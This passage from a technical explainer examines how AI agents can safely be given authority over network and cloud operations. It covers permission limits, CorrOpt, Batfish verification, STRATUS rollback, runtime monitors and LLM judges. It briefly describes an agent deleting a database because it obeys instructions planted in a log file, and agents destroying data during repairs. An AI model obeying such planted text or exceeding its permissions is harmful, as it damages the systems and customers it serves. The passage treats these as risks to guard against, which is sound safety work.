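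Bilal and colleagues divide write tools into tools that propose changes and tools that execute them. An agent that can draft a rollback but has no tool to run it remains advisory. At the highest of their four levels, a system may observe continuously but execute changes only inside "a narrow action envelope".

The definition describes how to build such systems but is not evidence that anyone has done it well. Of the 13 operational systems the survey examined, five could propose or execute limited changes. None came with an evaluation of the whole chain, from proposal through an independent check to execution and rollback. Bilal and colleagues also warn that even a sound gate protects only the properties in its model. It guarantees nothing if the evidence is out of date, the checking program has a fault, or a device carries out the command incorrectly.

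### Five kinds of narrowness

People often call a system narrow when it is limited in only one way. The table separates five limits and applies each to the payment service.

| Limit | What it restricts | A narrow setting | What a wide setting allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The problems the system may handle | High memory use in the payment service | Restarting healthy copies because of a network fault |
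| Target | The things it may change | Copies in one region | Carrying one wrong diagnosis into every region |
| Permission | The operations it may perform | Restart, but not delete or reconfigure | Deleting stored data to free memory |
| Rate | How often it may act, and on how many targets at once | One copy at a time, at most three an hour | Restarting all six copies together |
| Duration | How long it may work on an incident, and how long its authority lasts | Ten minutes per incident, with renewal every 90 days | Restarting a leaking release for weeks |

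Giving an agent a narrow task does not limit what it can do. An agent told to handle only memory problems can still delete a database if its account has administrator rights, either because it misunderstands its task or because it follows instructions that somebody planted in a log file. The team has to restrict the agent through its account permissions and tools, where its reasoning cannot change the limits.

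To limit rate and duration, Bilal and colleagues propose budgets that cap the number of tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, the elapsed time, and the risk of a change that breaks a rule. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, hand over to a person, or roll back. One reason to limit duration is that errors accumulate. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* cites an April 2026 report from Microsoft Research in which agents built on leading models corrupted documents 25% of the time, on average, over workflows of 20 steps. Editing documents differs from repairing servers, though, and newer models may do better.

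### Small permissions with wide effects

All five limits restrict what the system does but don't directly limit the consequences. Permission to restart one process carries little risk when that process is one of six copies of a payment service, but it is dangerous when the process is the only login server, because every service that needs a login fails with it. In Facebook's 2021 outage, a single maintenance command disconnected the company's backbone network.

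Physical equipment creates similar dependencies. Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks*, describe breakout cables, which split one fast port into several slower links. To repair one faulty link in such a cable, a technician also has to take three healthy links out of service.

A team can also limit the effect of each action directly. Bilal and colleagues suggest a gate that allows an action only if the number of users it affects stays below a fixed maximum. The gate has to estimate that number from a map of which services depend on which, so an undocumented dependency can make the estimate too low. Small effects can also add up. Ten restarts or disabled links may each be harmless alone but together remove the last spare capacity, so the gate needs to consider the state of the whole system rather than examine each action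 separately.

### A worked example: disabling faulty links

Zhuo and colleagues built CorrOpt, a controller that does this for a common fault in data centres. Networks carry data in small units called packets. A dirty connector or a bent fibre can corrupt some of them, and a switch discards any packet it cannot decode. Losing one packet in 10,000 can halve the speed of a widely used transfer protocol. Sending less traffic does not help, because the loss rate on a corrupting link depends little on how busy the link is. Technicians have to repair the link, and they took two days on average to resolve a ticket. Until then, software can disable the link and let traffic take other paths.

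Disabling too many links would replace corruption with congestion. CorrOpt therefore protects the paths from each rack of servers to the spine, the top tier of switches. For every rack *i*, it requires

active paths of *i* / all paths of *i* ≥ *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is a minimum share that the operator chooses. Within that constraint, it selects the links to disable so that those still in service do as little harm as possible. The harm from each corrupting link is a penalty that rises with its loss rate.

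In one example, a rack's switch, T, has links to five middle switches, each of which has five links to the spine, so T has 5 × 5 = 25 paths to the spine. The operator requires 60% of these paths, or 15, to stay available, and 16 of the links are corrupting packets.

The usual method at the time made each decision at a single switch. If every switch must keep 60% of its five upward links, it may disable two. When T disables two, it can still reach three middle switches. If each of those also disables two, T keeps 3 × 3 = 9 of its 25 paths, or 36%, although every switch is within its own limit.

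A stricter local limit fixes this. The fractions of links kept at the two tiers multiply, so each switch has to keep √0.6, or about 77%, of its links. A switch with five links can therefore disable at most one. The rack keeps its 15 paths, but the method disables only four of the 16 corrupting links.

CorrOpt counts paths across the whole network and can disable 12 links. It disables T's links to two middle switches, which leaves T with exactly 15 paths. T no longer uses those two switches, so disabling their ten links to the spine removes none of its remaining paths. In a real data centre, other racks use the same switches, so the controller repeats the count for every rack.

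Choosing the best set of links to disable can take impractically long in a large network, so CorrOpt works in two stages. When a link starts corrupting packets, a fast check counts the paths each rack would have left without it. This took 100 to 300 milliseconds on the largest network tested. When a repaired link returns to service, a slower search finds the best combination of the remaining corrupting links to disable, in under a minute.

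The four lists for this controller are short. The precondition is a measured loss rate above a threshold, and the condition it must never break is that each rack keeps a minimum share of its paths. The action succeeds if traffic stops using the corrupting link, and switching the link back on undoes it. One false reading takes one link out of service. Even a long series of false readings cannot leave a rack below its minimum if the controller's map of the network is correct.

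### What CorrOpt achieved, and what it missed

The results are now about ten years old, and those for disabling links come from simulations that Zhuo and colleagues based on the layouts and fault records of two production data centres from October to December 2016. When each rack had to keep 75% of its paths, CorrOpt reduced corruption losses by three to six orders of magnitude compared with the switch-by-switch method. At 25%, the two methods performed equally because either could disable nearly every corrupting link. With minimums between 50% and 75%, up to 15% of corrupting links had to stay in service.

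The cloud provider already had an older kind of closed loop that disabled links automatically. Zhuo and colleagues estimated that corruption losses would have been about 100 times higher without it.

The provider deployed only the advisory part of CorrOpt, in about 70 data centres. It told technicians which repair to try first. When they followed the advice, the first repair worked 80% of the time, up from 50% before. Across nearly 2,000 tickets, however, the success rate was only 58%. The researchers read 322 of those tickets and found that technicians had ignored the recommendation in 30% of them.

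These figures are hard to reconcile. If 70% of repairs followed the advice and succeeded 80% of the time, the rest must have succeeded only about 7% of the time to give an overall rate of 58%. Technicians without advice had succeeded 50% of the time, so the tickets the researchers read were probably not typical.

CorrOpt's constraint also ignores how much traffic each path carries. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) describes a network in which one link corrupts packets and a break in another fibre then causes congestion. If the first link is losing only about one packet in 100,000, the slowest connections do better with it in service, so an operator who had already disabled it should switch it back on when the fibre breaks. CorrOpt would not do this, because it only counts paths and because it leaves a corrupting link off until somebody repairs it.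 Zhuo and colleagues chose to count paths because that method works where operators cannot predict traffic.

So a narrow controller can pass its own checks and still make the service worse. But its rule is short enough that outsiders can find the missing condition and build a small network that exposes it. An operator can then add a test for congestion. A similar gap is much harder to find in an open-ended agent because there is no complete rule to examine.

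### How many successful runs are enough?

Operators can study a rule to learn what a system should do, but they need a record of its runs to learn how often it fails in practice. A narrow task also makes that failure rate easier to estimate, because it produces many runs of the same kind.

Let *q* be the failure rate, which is 1 − *p* in the approval rule. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

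(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

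The approval rule shows how strong a record each action needs. With the earlier figures, approval costs $6,000 in delay and reviewers catch 60% of errors, so acting alone is cheaper when *q* is below 6,000/(0.6*H*). In the table, the 95% bound on *q* must be below that threshold, not just the team's best guess.

| Harm from a wrong action | Failure rate must be below | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day | Time at one run a week |
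|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 300 | 15 days | 6 years |
| $5 million | 0.2% | 1,500 | 75 days | 29 years |
| $100 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years | 577 years |

A routing change that runs once a week and could cause $5 million of harm will realistically never have a long enough record to justify letting the system make it alone. The system can do the $5,000 restart alone even without a record, because waiting for approval costs more than approval could save at any failure rate.

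The bound holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 restarts took place during ten incidents, with 30 in each, and all the restarts in an incident succeeded or failed together. The team then has only ten independent observations, and a failure rate as high as 26% remains plausible. Similarly, a record gathered entirely on quiet weekdays contains no evidence about the busiest shopping day of the year.

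Failures also have to be visible. If the success test detects only half of them, the bound doubles, and 300 apparently clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 2%. Such a test could miss, for example, a restart that hides a memory leak without fixing it.

Shadow mode can add cases without risk, but it tests only the system's choice of action, not what would have happened if the system had carried it out.

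The record also describes a particular system in a particular environment. If a supplier replaces the model every month, an agent that acts 20 times a day completes 600 runs with each version, which can show a failure rate below 0.5% at best. Runs with the previous version are still useful evidence if the new one behaves similarly, but the formula can't measure how useful. A change to the network can weaken the record just as much, even if the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues would withdraw a system's authority after any material change to its evidence, tools or operating conditions, and return it to shadow mode until it has new results.

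They also consider the production evidence for Narya, a system that protects virtual machines from predicted failures, to be strong because its actions and safety conditions are narrow. For a first closed loop, they recommend an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically.

### Do fixed rules lead back to simple chores?

A team could follow all this advice and end up with a system that does very little. Jim Frey, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that older AIOps platforms had fairly static rules that people had to change by hand. He said agents are attractive because they can gather data and draw their own conclusions about what to do next. According to the article, relying on rules and runbooks could limit agents to "specific, simple operations", as happened with the first AIOps products.

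In the same article, Jonathan Lebert, who leads AIOps work in the technology office of the consulting firm Booz Allen, proposes that agents reason about the problem and coordinate the work, while deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, validate and execute each action. In the payment incident, an agent could investigate by any method and conclude that the newest release is leaking memory. It would then request a rollback from a fixed program, which would check the preconditions and either perform the rollback or reject the request.

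This arrangement preserves much of the statistical argument. The rollback program's track record still applies when the team changes the model, because the program has not changed. The agent's choices need a separate track record, since a perfectly executed rollback of the wrong release is a failure, but the envelope limits the effects of a bad choice.

Neither Frey nor Lebert offers measurements, but Zhao and colleagues report a result that suggests procedures can both restrain an agent and help it reason. Flow-of-Action, a research system that makes agents follow standard operating procedures, located 64% of faults in a test environment, compared with 36% for an agent without the procedures. Researchers had injected those faults, so a procedure was more likely to fit them than it would be to fit a new kind of outage.

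Frey's objection is strongest for new kinds of outage. If the envelope contains no remedy for a fault, an agent can only advise, even when its diagnosis is correct. For example, Nissist, one of the two systems with write authority in Zhao and colleagues' audit, executes the actions its software supports and passes the rest to engineers. How much this limit matters depends on how common and how harmful such faults are. A few categories may cover nearly all incidents, as Digital Nasional Berhad reports for its network, but the rare remaining ones could still cause most of the harm.

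Lebert's validators are also rules that somebody has to maintain, so his proposal moves part of the manual work Frey describes without removing it. A broader system would need more validators. Zhao and colleagues expect greater authority to come from many narrow envelopes rather than one universal operator. With twenty envelopes, a team would have to consider whether the two in each of 190 pairs could interfere, for instance when one disables links while the other moves traffic onto them.

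Language models could reduce the work of writing the rules. Zhao and colleagues find that having a model write fault-detection rules for a cheaper program is often more practical than having it read every log. The same approach could work for repairs. An agent would draft a new rule after an incident, and an engineer would review it before the next incident. This would address much of Frey's complaint about manual changes, although each new rule would start with no record of successful runs.

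## What checks can stand between a proposed change and the live system?

An action envelope limits what a system may try, but a change inside the envelope can still be wrong. Automatic checks for mistakes can run before, during and after the change. Each kind catches different mistakes, which is easiest to see by following one faulty change through all of them.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, gives an example based on the configuration of a large university network. Router 1 connects the network to a customer, Router 3 connects it to an internet provider, and Router 2 leads to a private network. Suppose an agent has to give the customer a backup connection through Router 2 while keeping the provider's traffic out of the private network, which the customer still needs to reach.

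The agent's proposal contains two mistakes. One is in the list it adds to Router 2, which specifies the customer addresses for which the router should accept routes. The customer has two blocks of addresses, and the list omits one. Nobody will notice at first, because traffic for the omitted block still travels through Router 1. If Router 1 fails, that block loses its connection.

On Router 3, the agent adds a route that discards all traffic for the private network. But Router 3 shares such routes with its neighbours, so Router 1 now has two equal-cost routes to the private network. Router 1 splits traffic between the working route through Router 2 and the one through Router 3, which discards it, so about half of the customer connections that pass through Router 1 fail.

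### Permission and policy

The simplest check compares the proposal with a list of rules about which account may edit which routers, with which commands, and at what times. It catches an agent that edits the wrong router or tries to erase a configuration. It would allow the mistaken additions of a route and an address list here, because both are ordinary operations and the check does not calculate their effects.

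The gate can also restrict the form of a command. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs cloud services. Its gate rejects commands that delete a whole section of a cluster, open an interactive session, or chain several operations together. A program can easily check one simple command, but chained commands have too many possible combinations to check. The rules also blocked commands that would have left the agent hanging, which made up 10.5% of those issued by the version running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

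The rules have to cover routine work as well as obviously risky tasks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, cites a count of 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents, over 65% of which happened during bug fixing or setup. This may be because coding agents do those tasks most often, but a gate that checked only unusual requests would still have missed many of the failures.

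### Verifying the configuration

Network verification calculates what a configuration will do before anyone installs it. Batfish, an open-source tool that Fogel and colleagues introduced, does this in four stages:

1. It translates every router's configuration into a common model, whatever the manufacturer.
2. It simulates the routers exchanging routes until nothing changes. This gives each router's forwarding table, which determines whether the router drops a packet or passes it to a particular neighbour.
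3. It tests whether the forwarding tables have the properties that the team requires.
4. If a property fails, it produces a packet that violates it, traces the packet's path, and identifies the routes responsible.

The two most common properties to check are reachability (traffic arrives where it should) and isolation (traffic cannot arrive where it shouldn't). In a talk to network operators, Batfish developer Halperin (2019) gave some typical questions, such as whether all clients can reach the DNS server and whether any traffic can cross between two sites that should be separate.

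Batfish answers such questions for all packets, even though there are far too many to test one at a time. The addresses, ports and protocol number in a standard packet header take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. But a routing rule usually depends on only a few of those bits. The rule for the private network specifies the first 24 bits of the destination address and none of the other 80 bits in the header, so it applies equally to 2⁸⁰ different headers. Batfish now represents such sets of headers as binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no tests on individual bits, and calculates how each router divides them.

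The properties can be stated in terms of these sets. Let *H* be the packets that the customer may send through Router 1 to the private network. Let *R* be the packets in *H* that arrive by at least one path, and *D* the packets in *H* that some router drops on at least one path. Then

- isolation requires *R* to be empty;
- reachability requires *R* = *H*;
- multipath consistency requires *R* ∩ *D* to be empty, so that each packet either arrives on every path or fails on every path.

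The agent's change passes the reachability test because every packet can arrive through Router 2. But Router 3 drops the same packets on the other path, so *D* = *H* as well, and the change fails the multipath consistency test. Batfish runs that test by default. When Fogel and colleagues used it and two similar tests on two large university networks, they found many violations, most of which the operators confirmed as errors.

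The omitted address block is harder to find because it causes no problem while Router 1 works. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* points out that Batfish analyses one environment at a time, where an environment is the set of links that are up and the routes that neighbouring networks announce. Batfish therefore finds the omitted block only if it simulates a failure of Router 1 or of its link to the customer. A network with 100 links has 5,051 combinations of at most two failed links, and each needs its own simulation. The paper presents Minesweeper, which avoids these separate simulations by encoding the whole network as a logical circuit. A theorem prover can then check all packets, all environments and all combinations of up to *k* failures.

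### What verification takes on trust

Batfish simulates how routers should behave, so its answers are only as accurate as its model of them. In *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report that most of their trouble with the model came from behaviour that manufacturers had never documented. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes using a list that does not exist. The router might accept all the routes or reject them all, and if Batfish assumes the wrong one, every later calculation starts from the wrong routes. They rarely had trouble with differences between versions of the router software, which people commonly blame for errors in such models.

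By 2019 the developers were systematically testing odd configurations in an emulator and correcting the model. Brown and colleagues say this greatly reduced the errors but does not guarantee that the model matches reality. They also found that even a faulty model can expose serious mistakes, because some checks, such as checking that no two devices have the same address, depend very little on the details.

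The team's requirements can be wrong too. "These hosts should reach those hosts" could mean that every host in the first group must reach every host in the second, or only that at least one host in the first must reach one in the second. Verification can also report violations that do not matter, such as that the customer cannot reach a server using packets with forged source addresses, which the network drops on purpose. An engineer can ignore such a result, but an automatic gate will reject a good change because of it. The team then has to add exceptions, and a badly written exception could hide a real fault.

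Like CorrOpt's count of paths, a forwarding table contains no information about how much traffic will arrive, so a change can pass every reachability test and still overload a link.

### A trial on a copy

Trying the change on a copy of the network can close some of these gaps. A network digital twin is a virtual copy kept up to date with data from the real network. It may run simplified models or the routers' actual software. Running the actual software can reveal how a router treats a missing filter list, and adding realistic traffic can reveal congestion.

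A trial tests only the traffic and failures that the team includes. It would expose the failing connections if the team sent enough traffic through Router 1, but it would miss the omitted block unless the team also switched Router 1 off. The copy may also be out of date, for instance if a link has failed since the last update.

Another limit, noted in Belter and Głąbowski's September 2026 survey, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, is that a twin can predict what an action will do but not whether it is acceptable in current conditions. If the twin predicts that a repair will disconnect 200 customers for a minute, somebody still has to decide whether the repair is worth the outage.

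The Kubernetes dry run, which STRATUS uses where it can, is a much simpler trial. Kubernetes processes a command and returns the result without saving it. This catches invalid requests, but it cannot catch problems such as a memory leak in a new release, because the release never runs.

### Canaries and limits on rate

A canary is the first check to use real customers' traffic. For a software release, the team updates a few servers and compares their error rate with that of the rest. A small canary, like a short record of clean runs, can miss a rare fault. If a release breaks one connection in 1,000, the canary has to handle about 3,000 connections to have a 95% chance of including a broken one. In practice it needs more, because some connections fail anyway and the team has to distinguish those failures from ones the release caused.

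Routing changes are difficult to confine to a canary. If the agent changed only Router 3, that router would share its new route, and the failures would begin at Router 1. The agent could instead discard traffic for just 16 of the private network's 256 addresses, but routers prefer the more specific of two routes, so they would send all traffic for those 16 addresses to Router 3. This canary would expose the mistake because the 16 addresses would fail completely, whereas the full change causes a partial failure for all 256. With a different mistake, that difference could let the canary succeed even though the full change would fail.

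Limits on rate and blast radius help when a change has to go to many sites. For example, an agent might be allowed to change five sites every half hour in a network of 40 sites with the same three routers. The failing connections would appear at the first five sites, and the other 35 would be unaffected if somebody stopped the rollout in time. But the omitted address block would cause no symptoms, so after three and a half hours all 40 sites would have a faulty backup.

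A slow rollout also leaves the network in a mixture of old and new configurations. Bilal and colleagues consider deploying a new configuration without temporary faults harder than finding one. For example, a team might replace Router 3's discard rule with a filter on the provider's link. If the team removes the old rule before the filter is in place, the provider can reach the private network until the filter is added, even though the final configuration passed verification.

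Verification can also cover the intermediate configurations between the old state and the new one. Five edits made in a fixed order produce four of these. If the edits can take effect in any order, there are 30 possible intermediate configurations to check, which is a good reason to make changes one at a time.

### Checking the result and undoing the change

After making a change, the system has to check whether it worked. STRATUS checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether every component is healthy. In one experiment, a service was running the wrong program. All its components appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept investigating and installed the right program, after which 120 requests produced no errors.

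A result check can easily miss the failing connections in the routing example. Routers usually keep all the packets of one connection on one path, to stop them arriving out of order. A monitoring probe that always uses the same addresses and ports will therefore take the same path. If that path goes through Router 2, the probe will succeed every time while half of the customer's connections fail. Ten probes with different port numbers would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of all succeeding. The team would have to disconnect Router 1 to find the omitted address block.

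Rollback shortens the harm from a bad change, but another check must first detect the problem. In the routing example, rollback restores the old configurations of Routers 2 and 3. This requires a saved copy of each configuration and a working connection to each router. A bad routing change can cut that connection, so it is safer for the router itself to restore the old configuration unless somebody confirms the new one within, say, ten minutes. Rollback does not recover connections that failed before it took effect. The old configuration may also no longer be suitable, for instance if a link has failed since the change.

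### STRATUS: a guarantee built on rollback

Chen and colleagues turn the result check and rollback into a formal guarantee. Their system, STRATUS, has four agents. The detection agent looks for faults and the diagnosis agent looks for causes, both with read-only access. The mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and the undo agent reverses failed repairs by working backwards through a record of the changes. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, decides which agent runs next.

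STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score,

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

STRATUS's mitigation agent works in transactions, which are sequences of up to 20 commands. It records the state before a transaction and measures the severity again afterwards. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses all of them. The severity may rise during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state.

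Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression. It depends on three assumptions:

- **Single writer.** Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Bounded risk.** No transaction exceeds a fixed number of commands.

The proof goes step by step from the severity *b* at which the agents found the system. Reading data doesn't change the severity. A transaction that STRATUS keeps leaves the severity no higher than before, and one that it reverses returns the severity to its earlier level. So the severity is at most *b* whenever no transaction is in progress.

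This lets the agents try a repair, abandon it and try another. Chen and colleagues tested the approach on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into small cloud systems. The table shows the share of faults that agents running on GPT-4o repaired.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own agent | STRATUS | STRATUS without retries | STRATUS with retries but no undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (13 faults) | 46.2% | 69.2% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
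| ITBench (18 faults) | 9.2% | 50.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired nine faults with undo and three without it. Retries from a state that a failed repair had damaged seldom succeeded. On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected component restarted, so STRATUS could succeed by restarting components one by one. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not fix persistent faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

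The figures are also less precise than they look, since each AIOpsLab fault accounts for almost eight percentage points of the success rate. That rate ranged from 33% to 69% depending on how much randomness the model used, and the main result uses the best setting. Repairs on AIOpsLab took 13.5 minutes on average, compared with under four for the benchmark's own agent. In a separate test of detection, STRATUS recognised all 29 real faults but failed all three cases in which nothing was wrong. An agent that reports faults in a healthy system will try to repair it, so the protection against making things worse matters in those cases too.

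### When the guarantee fails

The assumption of faithful undo fails when the mitigation agent deletes data. Suppose a service has a severity of 12, and the agent deletes a folder of customer files, mistaking them for temporary data. Requests start to fail and the severity rises to 20, so STRATUS reverses the transaction. This restores the settings but not the files, and the alerts about the missing files continue. The severity ends at 16, above the promised limit of 12.

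STRATUS tries to prevent this by rejecting actions it cannot undo or replacing them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. But some commands destroy data without looking like deletions. For example, deploying a new release may convert a database to a format the old release cannot read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and they list data inside applications and interactions with outside systems among the practical limits of undo.

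An external message causes a different failure. Suppose the agent tells the payment service to resend 4,000 queued payments to a bank, and the severity rises. The undo agent restores the queue and the severity returns to 12. The proof still holds for everything STRATUS measures, but the bank has already received the payments and may have charged customers twice. The queue is full again, so each retry could resend the payments, and STRATUS allows up to nine. The remedy is to issue refunds, a new action with its own risks.

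The single-writer assumption covers only STRATUS's own agents. While a transaction is running, an engineer might increase the payment service from three copies to ten because traffic is rising. If the transaction then fails, undo could return the service to three copies and overload it. A memory leak can also degrade the service when no agent or engineer has changed anything, so the severity can pass *b* even though the agents have made nothing worse.

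The bound on risk limits the number of commands, but not how long they take or how much harm they do. In the faulty-image example, the severity doubled before the undo. Chen and colleagues call this part of the path "hidden" because the other agents do not see it, although customers do.

The severity score can also fall while customers are worse off. If an alert counts for 1 and a broken service agreement for 3, a change that clears four alerts and breaks one more agreement lowers the score by 1, so STRATUS keeps it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* compares transactional no-regression to a rollback mechanism, and the comparison seems right. Transactional no-regression adds a clear rule for when to roll back, but it has the same limits as the rollback it relies on.

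### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance keeps a trusted controller ready to take over from the system's current state, whereas rollback returns the system to an earlier one. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system while a monitor checks its state. If the system is about to leave a safe region, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The advanced controller does not need to be predictable, as long as the monitor switches in time and the simple controller works.

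For example, an AI controller might distribute traffic across several links to reduce delay, with a rule that no link may exceed 80% of its capacity. The trusted controller uses a fixed distribution that engineers have tested. Suppose the monitor reads the load every two seconds, the fixed distribution needs five seconds to take effect, and the load on a link can rise by one percentage point per second. The load could rise by seven points in the seven seconds before the switch takes effect, so the monitor has to hand over at 73%. If the load can rise by three points per second, the monitor has to hand over at 59%. The faster the load can rise, the less of the link's capacity the AI controller can use.

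This arrangement suits continuous control better than incident repair. A cut cable can suddenly shift a large load onto another link, leaving the monitor no time to react unless the links have spare capacity. Incidents also usually begin outside the safe region, and no simple controller can fix an unfamiliar fault. The best available fallback may be to stop all automatic changes and call an engineer.

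Belter and Głąbowski find that researchers have extended Simplex to neural networks and to groups of agents, but that there is still no general way to assure many different controllers that share a network. One controller may switch off equipment to save energy while another adds capacity to reduce delay. Each action can serve its own goal, yet together they can degrade the service. Applications from different developers can conflict in this way in O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile radio networks. The existing remedies mostly follow fixed rules, which may block some actions or reverse them after performance has dropped.

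The survey also finds no unified way to tell when an earlier approval has expired. Batfish might pass a routing change at 10:00 on the assumption that every link is working. If a link fails at 10:05 and the agent makes the change at 10:10, the result no longer applies. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind every decision, monitoring them, and rechecking the decision when any assumption changes. For the routing change, the record would include the configurations and link states that Batfish used.

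The proposal is still a design, and experimental evaluation is among its open problems. It is unclear how to extract a complete set of assumptions from a neural network, or how to choose between controllers whose goals can't be measured on the same scale. Checks can also be too slow. Some O-RAN controllers have between 10 milliseconds and one second to act, while Batfish takes minutes to analyse a network with thousands of devices. Fast control loops therefore need limits that engineers have verified in advance and a program can check almost instantly.

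### A second language model as judge

A team can also use a second language model to review the first one's proposal. Given the incident, the proposed change and the reasons for it, the second model may detect that the change does not match the request. Formal verification can't do this unless somebody has turned the request into a testable property.

Delay and false alarms cost more than running the judge model itself. With the invented figures from the approval rule, ten seconds of review costs $83 in delay, compared with $6,000 for a human reviewer. If the judge catches 30% of wrong proposals, it is worth using for any action whose failure would cost more than about $5,600. But if it also rejects 5% of correct proposals, and each of those rejections adds half an hour of delay, the threshold rises to about $53,000.

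Judges also tend to share errors with the model they review. Both may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Even very different models can be misled by the same faulty sensor or by an instruction an attacker planted in a log. In the routing example, the agent had to keep the provider's traffic out of the private network, so it added a discard rule on the provider's router. A judge could easily follow the same reasoning and approve the rule without noticing that Router 3 shares it.

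Adding more judges does not solve this. Three judges that each catch 60% of wrong proposals independently would together miss only 6.4%. But if half of the wrong proposals rest on a mistake that all the judges share, they would together miss 53%, and adding more judges that share the mistake could not bring that below 50%.

Experience with STRATUS, whose model reviews its own earlier attempts, is mixed. In eight ITBench problems, the model easily found and fixed mistakes such as an invented image name. Such mistakes accounted for 44.2% of the commands that changed the system. However, the model found them only after the command had run and the problem had appeared in the system. Chen and colleagues also say that discussions and debates between agents do not suit operations work, which requires quick results and careful reasoning about safety. Zhao and colleagues accept that a model's review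 of its own work can expose inconsistencies, but not that it can replace a check of the service.

A judge is therefore more useful when it has evidence that the first model did not produce. For example, it could have Batfish also calculate whether the customer can still reach the private network on every path, or with Router 1 switched off. Either test would have exposed a mistake in the agent's proposal. The judge should be able to block a change or request another test, but not approve a change that has failed one.

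## Which closed loops have measured results in production?

A closed loop's changes can all pass their checks and still leave customers no better off. Finding out whether the loop helps requires comparing what happened with it to what would have happened without it. Very few operators have published such a comparison.

### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade each system in their survey by the strongest test that anyone has reported for it.

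| Grade | Test | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | None | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1: benchmark | Offline data or injected faults | Accuracy relative to other systems | Behaviour when faults arise naturally |
| E2: production replay | Past incidents, analysed offline | Accuracy on a realistic mix of incidents | Performance without hindsight |
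| E3: deployment or user study | Use by real staff or in a live service | People use the system | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4: controlled outcome | A live comparison, planned in advance, that measures recovery and harm | Whether outcomes improved | – |

The step from E3 to E4 matters most here. Suppose the payment company switches on a loop that restarts leaking copies, and outages fall from ten a month to six. The loop may have caused the drop, but the developers may also have fixed a bug that month, or traffic may have fallen. Companies also tend to automate after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually closer to normal whatever they do. An operator can rule out these explanations by randomly assigning similar machines to the new or old treatment over the same period, so that traffic and bug fixes affect both groups alike.

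A grade applies only to the tested part of a system. If a company uses a data collector in production but has tested only on past incidents the language model that reads the data, the model's diagnoses have only offline evidence.

Of the 22 language-model systems in the survey, 12 have some E3 evidence and none has E4. Most of the E3 evidence concerns advice or investigation. Of the two systems with write authority, STRATUS has only benchmark results, and Nissist has a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Zhao and colleagues observe that there is less evidence for systems with more authority, because testing an action in production exposes real customers to mistakes. In a literature search that ran until August 2026, they found only one E4 result, for Narya, a 2020 Microsoft system without a language model.

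### How Narya acts on a warning

Narya protects the virtual machines that customers rent on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Many virtual machines share one physical server, called a host, and all of them go down if the host fails. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) includes the log of one such failure. At 6 p.m. on 14 March, a model estimated a 70% chance that a host with 16 virtual machines would fail. Nobody acted on the warning. The host crashed 31 hours later, when it had 17 virtual machines. An automatic restart failed, and it took 74 minutes to get the customers' machines running elsewhere. Engineers later suspected a faulty disk.

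Narya predicts such failures with 51 rules written by engineers and a machine-learning model. One rule flags a host if its processor reports an internal error twice in 30 days. The model runs every hour, using more than 2,000 features computed from over 100 series of measurements. It flags a host if it estimates the chance of failure within the next seven days at above 50%. Its median warning comes 2.4 days before the failure.

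About 79% of the hosts Narya flagged had the suspected fault, and it flagged about 51% of the hosts that failed from the faults it looks for. Because about one flag in five is a false alarm, a drastic response would often interrupt customers unnecessarily.

Narya chooses among a few plans that engineers have defined in advance:

| Plan | What happens to the host |
|---|---|
| Move and repair | Accept no new virtual machines, move the existing ones elsewhere, then send the host for diagnosis |
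| Move and return | Accept no new virtual machines, move the existing ones, then put the host back into service after a set time |
| Soft reboot | Accept no new virtual machines and reload the host's operating system while preserving the customers' machines |
| Avoid | Place new virtual machines elsewhere if possible, then return to normal after a set time |
| Do nothing | Carry on as before, as a baseline for the other plans |

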